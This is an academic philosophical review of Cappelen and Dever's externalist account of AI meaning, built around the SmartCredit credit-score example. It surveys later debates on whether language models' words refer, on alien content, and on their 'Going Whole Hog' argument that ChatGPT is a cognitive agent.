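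Scott Soames and Peter Hanks explain predication through acts, and they take a proposition to be a type of act. The proposition that Lucie is high risk is the act-type of predicating high risk of Lucie, and two people who think that she is high risk both perform acts of this type. This explains what a list lacks, because someone who reads out "Lucie, high risk" as a list hasn't applied the property to her.

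The explanation seems to require a thinker who can perform the act. Cappelen and Dever therefore borrow from teleosemantics and propose that a state predicates if it has the function of producing judgements that guide action. SmartCredit's output looks like a good candidate, since its function is to produce a judgement about Lucie that decides whether the bank gives her a mortgage. The empty box on the form doesn't have that function until somebody ticks it.

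However, the word "judgement" may reintroduce predication, since judging that Lucie is high risk already involves applying that property to her. If the judgement belongs to the bank's staff, SmartCredit's predication depends on theirs. Cappelen and Dever, as externalists, could accept that, but so could a sceptic who thinks machines have only derived content. If the judgement is SmartCredit's own, the proposal doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how SmartCredit can make a judgement.

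SmartCredit's function also needs a source other than natural selection. Its designers may have given it a function by building it to assess applicants. Training may have given it one by keeping changes to the weights that improved the scores. Or the function may come from the bank's continued reliance on the outputs. Landau and Keren describe a similar view, held by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that functions can arise through design, learning and the stabilizing of successful behaviour.

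These sources of function usually occur together, but one can occur without the others. In Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a human being. Shea thinks the copy's states would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it as the copy learned from its surroundings. Similarly, a random process could happen to produce a network with exactly SmartCredit's weights. If function comes from training or design, this network's outputs would not be about anyone, but if function comes from use, they may come to be about people once a bank relies on them.

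SmartCredit's output could apply the property of being high risk to Lucie without asserting that she has it. Someone who says "If Lucie is high risk, the bank will refuse her" does the same. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether SmartCredit asserts anything, because philosophers disagree about what assertion is, even when the speaker is a person. Some think that a speaker who asserts something commits to defending it. SmartCredit can't defend its score when Lucie complains, though the bank can. Others define assertion by the rule that one should assert only what one knows, or by the intention to make a hearer believe something.

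The question may be hard to postpone in this way. Soames treats predicating as neutral, so a person can predicate high risk of Lucie while merely considering the idea. Hanks holds that predicating ordinarily involves taking a position on how things are. If he is right, an account of how SmartCredit predicates must already explain much of what makes an assertion a commitment.

### Rival theories and a changing loan system

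By this point, Cappelen and Dever have used Kripke for "high risk", Evans for "Lucie" and teleosemantics for predication. This is an odd combination, since Evans presented his theory as a correction of Kripke's. They justify it in a chapter 5 footnote by endorsing "metasemantic pluralism", the view that different expressions can get their content by different means. In chapter 7, however, they justify it by saying that they endorse none of the frameworks and use them to show how theories made for humans might extend to machines.

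The justification in chapter 7 is easier to defend. Someone who already accepts one of the theories can learn how it might apply to SmartCredit without accepting the others. But this justification doesn't establish what Lucie's score means. Pluralism might, if it includes a reason for applying a particular theory to a particular part of the output. That reason matters most when a system's history and its present use suggest different meanings.

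In their final chapter, Cappelen and Dever describe a bank with a system that answers "yes" or "no" to loan applications. The bank first trains it to avoid defaults, so the staff can take a "yes" to mean that the applicant will probably repay. Then the bank notices that some defaults cost it hardly anything, and retrains the system to avoid only the costly ones. An applicant who will probably default on a small loan may now get a "yes".

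A bank that cares about the costs of errors could also keep its original predictions and change only the probability of default at which it refuses a loan. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) compares this strategy with training directly on the costs, for cases where one type of error is worse than another. Both lead to equally good decisions with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but if the model is limited, training on the costs can produce better decisions than any choice of cut-off. The retrained system may therefore no longer estimate the chance of default, in which case adjusting the cut-off would not recover that estimate.

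Finally, the bank retrains the system to promote the bank's overall health. It may now approve someone who will probably default, perhaps because her business brings in other customers, or because of a pattern that no one at the bank has noticed. If the first training fixed the meaning of "yes", many of the system's answers are now false. If its present function fixes the meaning, they may be true, but they are no longer about the applicant; they are about the bank. Knowledge maximization helps little, because the staff would need some idea of what the system now responds to before they could learn much from it. By now nobody knows what "yes" means, and an applicant who gets that answer can't tell whether the bank expects her to repay the loan.

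## Critics, language models and the authors' later views, 2022 to 2026

The changes of theory from chapter to chapter also troubled an early reviewer. Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, praises Cappelen and Dever for presenting the externalist theories clearly, but thinks they give too little reason for switching theories. They also don't say whether a theory that runs into trouble has failed for good or might be rescued by more research. Their statement in chapter 7 that they endorse none of the theories partly answers this, since they needn't refute one before trying the next, but it still doesn't show which of the difficulties are fatal.

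Mścisławski also complains that Cappelen and Dever never explain what they mean by content or state their assumptions about what exists. They could reply that a credit score needs only a thin notion of content, tied to truth and falsity. That notion became a problem later, when they considered systems whose contents might not be true or false.

In his *Philosophical Quarterly* review of Cappelen and Dever's book, Nikhil Mahant says it starts from the premise that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding words from a person, and tries to explain how the outputs get those contents. Several philosophers now deny that the outputs have these contents, although chatbots have made the premise more tempting by writing whole essays in ordinary English.

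### Learning from text

SmartCredit learns from cases that people have labelled, but a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mostly by predicting missing words in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then usually train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, notes that the 2021 book doesn't specifically address these models. Most of the text a language model learns from has no labels, so the book's account of "high risk" doesn't apply directly. If the model's words refer to anything, that is probably because the people who wrote the text were already referring to things.

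Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagine a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land until it can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. It has never been on land, so it can't connect the word with coconuts, and Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with Kripke's point that speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about. In their example, a logic student called Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing, because they, unlike Luke, don't belong to a community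 whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The text a language model learns from has this history too, whether or not the model has access to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen, who discuss *Making AI Intelligible* by name, think the standard externalist theories may fit language models as they are, whereas Cappelen and Dever thought those theories too human-centred to apply to AI. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they count its ability to converse normally as some evidence that it does. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer.

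They end by imagining a man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through messages on a screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires seeing or touching things. It is less effective against someone who doubts that a model means anything by its words, because Izzy is human and readers will assume he has thoughts and intentions.

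### Whether reference needs an intention

Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use a name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this can't require explicit thoughts about reference or speech communities, since children use names successfully without them. It might require an implicit intention to follow the community's usage. They leave open whether a language model can have one, and cite Gary Ostertag, who argues that it can't.

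Koch argues that a language model can refer to things by name without having intentions. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models have no mental states, and he separates learning a name from using it later. Someone who already knows the name "Obama" usually says it without any intention about how other people use it, and she still refers to Obama as long as she doesn't intend to use the name differently. When she first learns the name, however, something has to tie her future use to that of the people she learned it from. In humans an intention does this, but Koch argues that a language model's design can do it instead, because engineers build the model to go on using words as its training texts use them.

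Koch thinks a model's design rules out cases like Kripke's, in which someone names an aardvark Napoleon, just as well as an intention does. His argument closely resembles Cappelen and Dever's anthropocentric abstraction, though he believes Kripke could have accepted it.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Green doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as people do, because models represent words by statistical patterns, and a model that can't see a beach ball can't describe it as red in the way a sighted person can. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what engineers build the models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that the causal theory never required speakers to be able to recognize what they refer to.

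Green's own proposal relies on J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which Green explains as producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. He can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and his word "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Language models are good at grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings too. Koch objects that the speaker must also intend the sounds to belong to the language. If an English speaker's cough happens to sound like "go", she hasn't said "go". But a cough doesn't depend on grammar, so Green can agree that it isn't a word and still deny that speakers need such an intention.

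*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite conclusion. It argues that outputs need the right kind of intentions behind them to have meanings, that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that deference to other speakers can't replace them. It still allows that people can use the outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. This is a problem for knowledge maximization, because the outputs could then be informative without having meanings, like tree rings.

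*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes an intermediate position. It argues against Koch that a model's names aren't connected to human chains of communication, but accepts that its sentences have meaning and truth-value derivatively. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that human speech has two kinds of meaning, one that comes from the speaker's beliefs and intentions and one that words have in the language whatever the speaker has in mind, and that a language model's output has only the second. On this view, the sceptics are right that models differ from people but wrong to conclude that the models' words mean nothing.

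### Grindrod's use of Evans and Millikan

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks philosophers have relied too much on theories of how thoughts get their content. Explaining that may be quite different from explaining how someone uses a word that already has a meaning. Teleosemantic theories of thought usually require a function that concerns the world. Grindrod doubts that predicting words gives a model one, because a model could learn to predict the words of a sophisticated artificial language in which no word stood for anything.

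Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière had suggested that later training might supply the function, for example when people reward a model for true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model's text has meaning, since models already wrote impressive text without it. This objection was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since made much heavier use of later training, including rewards for programs that run correctly and for right answers in mathematics.

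Grindrod himself turns to theories of public language. Cappelen and Dever had used the idea of a dominant source from Evans's 1973 paper. Grindrod points out that he instead uses Evans's later book, *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which describes *naming practices*. A naming practice is a body of information that a community associates with a name. Its *producers* deal directly with the name's bearer and can add to the information. Its *consumers* only get the information from others, but still use the name in the full sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

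According to Grindrod, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It has stored much of the information associated with those names, and it can rephrase and expand on this when people ask. Even models without special training do fairly well at identifying which words in a sentence name people, places or organizations. Grindrod likes the consumer view because it allows that models can refer while conceding to the sceptics that they depend on people to keep names connected to things. The claim that models are only consumers fits those that learn from text alone. It is harder to defend for a system that also receives photographs or controls a robot, though Evans would call such a system a producer only if it could recognize the thing it names.

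Evans also required a speaker to show that they intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, but whether it is needed is the point in dispute. Evans had a good reason for it, since many names have more than one bearer. If a chatbot writes "Lucie is high risk", its training text probably mentions thousands of women called Lucie, and the fact that the chatbot was designed to continue human usage doesn't determine which of them the name refers to.

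In practice, the conversation can often settle what the name refers to. If an employee of the bank has typed in Lucie's details, the chatbot has presumably taken the name from the employee's message. Koch allows a chatbot to borrow a name's reference in this way, though usually only for the length of the chat. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can help determine what an earlier word referred to. If so, the bank's next letter to Lucie might help make the chatbot's sentence about her. Both suggestions replace an intention with facts about use, but their implications are less clear when nobody has supplied the context, as when a chatbot begins a story with the name.

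Grindrod's second theory is Millikan's account of words, which doesn't require the speaker to have any particular state of mind. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs because they have a history of doing so. The ants' marks in the sand don't belong to this history, since they looked like words only by coincidence. A language model has learned from a record of people using words for their purposes. Grindrod argues that these purposes help explain why the model produces a particular word, and that its sentences therefore belong to the same history.

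A much simpler program might choose each word by looking only at the previous word. Grindrod denies that its words are meaningful in the same way, because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people used them. But this program also produces common phrases because people found them useful, so the difference seems to be a matter of degree. If meaning depends on how much of the history a system has captured, Grindrod needs to explain how much is enough, or accept that some outputs are only partly meaningful.

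### Contents that humans may lack

Koch, Green and Grindrod all want a model's words to mean what the same words mean in a human conversation. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that the meanings differ. Their 2021 book adapted human theories of meaning to machines, but in the later paper they allow that some systems might need a fundamentally different theory. These systems might also have *alien content*, content that no human language can currently express.

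Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and picks out a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may fit no human category. Even an output in English could have content alien to humans, because the words might not mean what they mean when people use them. A language model's sentences might, for instance, express constraints on probabilities and have no truth conditions.

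Translation requires the same content in both languages, so it can't work here. Cappelen and Dever propose two substitutes. One is *bridging*, which means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one. The human content might be similar to the alien one or overlap with it, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. If no human content is similar or overlapping, the interpreter can look for one that plays a corresponding role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, so it differs in content from "I am in pain", which is a report. Someone who only had reports could still understand a good deal by treating every "ouch" as a report of pain.

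*Integration* means acquiring the alien content. Suppose a system's red light flashes when it detects some unfamiliar property, and people introduce the word "gloobish". With *semantic deference*, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce a word like this, but it doesn't bring them much closer to the property. With *metasemantic deference*, "gloobish" means the property itself because people defer to the system, and the word would be a real addition to the language.

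Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether metasemantic deference to a machine is possible. Human deference may require respect for someone who knows more, and a machine might not know anything. Putnam's example of elms and beeches gives some reason to think it is possible, since people regularly borrow a word's reference from experts without understanding the distinction behind it. But those people share most of their other concepts with the experts, and they might not share them with an alien system.

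### The pet rock

If content can be this unfamiliar, almost anything might seem to have it. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of speakers. Alex replies that she is applying human standards, and that the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says.

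Cappelen and Dever answer with an analogy. Creatures without money or jobs could still have a recession, perhaps through a collapse in barter. But they couldn't have one just because they all needed haircuts, since a recession is a kind of economic slowdown and needing haircuts wouldn't explain a slowdown. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, a theory of content has to explain how something comes to have them, and the position of quartz crystals can't explain that.

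This rules out the rock, but it assumes that the alien content has truth conditions. For cases where the content might not have them, Cappelen and Dever ask what role contents play, such as making it possible to assess actions as rational. They describe an AI system for guiding the global economy whose outputs are probability distributions over strategies in certain games. Treating these as contents may be reasonable if that makes the best sense of how well the system guides the economy. But the role needs to be narrower than this, because people can also assess how well a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and few would conclude that the thermostat has alien thoughts.

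In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund doubts that we need theories about theories of content. Cappelen and Dever accept endless levels of such theories, but Eklund objects that if each level determines the one below it, nothing ever finally determines what a word means. He suggests that knowledge maximization may just be a very general theory of content, from which more specific theories for humans or machines follow. This would stop the regress and leave the principle just as useful to Cappelen and Dever.

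Eklund also separates three things that Cappelen and Dever call alien. A system might have a predicate for a category that humans have never named, like the factor behind the early deaths. Its sentences might be made of parts that are neither names nor predicates. Or its sentences might have no truth conditions. Eklund thinks the first is plainly possible but not very alien, since the new predicate works like any other. The other two are more radical, but he believes they are also possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them. He warns, however, that strange sentences can have ordinary meanings. In some language, "mortal senile wise" might mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

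In their last section, Cappelen and Dever apply alien content to existential risk. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure humans or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm. If an AI system has no concepts of injury and harm, nobody can give it that instruction. Cappelen and Dever conclude that people must settle whether AI content is alien before they can think about aligning AI goals with human ones. They suggest looking for an alien concept whose content depends on facts about human flourishing, or one that plays a similar role.

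The conclusion seems too strong. People train guide dogs to keep their owners out of traffic without first deciding whether dogs have a concept of injury. Developers can likewise test whether a system's behaviour injures anyone. Knowing the system's concepts would matter most in untested situations, where it might follow a concept that had matched "harm" only in the tests.

In discussing explainable AI, Cappelen and Dever point to European data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. If the considerations behind Lucie's score were alien, no sentence she understood could state them exactly. The bank could offer her only an approximation, such as the nearest human consideration, and it would need to know how close that was to the real one.

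### Whole hog

In the alien-content paper, Cappelen and Dever said that AI systems plausibly have no beliefs or desires. They have since changed their minds about language models, and in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with a mind as well as a language.

Their "Hog Argument" starts from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. It then adds what they call holistic network assumptions, which link one mental capacity to others. If answering a question requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief, a system that answers questions has beliefs. Further links lead to desires and intentions, and the conclusion is that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents.

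Cappelen and Dever reject the reply that a language model is "just" a program that predicts words. Describing the mechanism doesn't rule out that the system has other properties, just as describing a person's cells doesn't rule out that she has beliefs. They also reject what they call the performance-existence fallacy, which is to infer from a system's mistakes that it lacks a capacity. People, for example, can do arithmetic even though they sometimes make mistakes.

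These are fair points against quick dismissals, but it is hard to accept both of the first two steps of the argument. A pocket calculator answers when asked what 7 times 8 is, and few people think it believes anything. If that counts as answering, then answering doesn't imply belief. If "answers" covers only cases that do imply belief, a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT has been observed answering. Alfred, the engineer in the 2021 book, would call it loose talk to say that it answers. Eklund makes a related point about AI content in general, that people may describe AI systems as having contents simply because it is useful to treat them that way. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT's answers are far more varied than a calculator's and fit together far better. That makes it more plausible that ChatGPT answers in the sense that implies belief, but the claim then rests on the whole pattern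 of its behaviour and is no longer a simple observation from which the rest of the argument follows.

If the argument succeeds, it changes the dispute about reference, because a language model with intentions could satisfy Kripke's condition in the ordinary way, and Koch wouldn't need the design to take the place of an intention. Koch likewise says that dropping his assumption about mental states would only help his case. Cappelen and Dever have continued in this direction. The *Publications* page of Cappelen's research centre lists their draft "AI Interpretationalism" and a forthcoming paper, "Introspective Machines", on whether language models are better than humans at self-reflection.

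The Hog Argument barely applies to SmartCredit, which doesn't hold conversations or make suggestions, so explaining what Lucie's credit score of 550 means still depends on the 2021 account.
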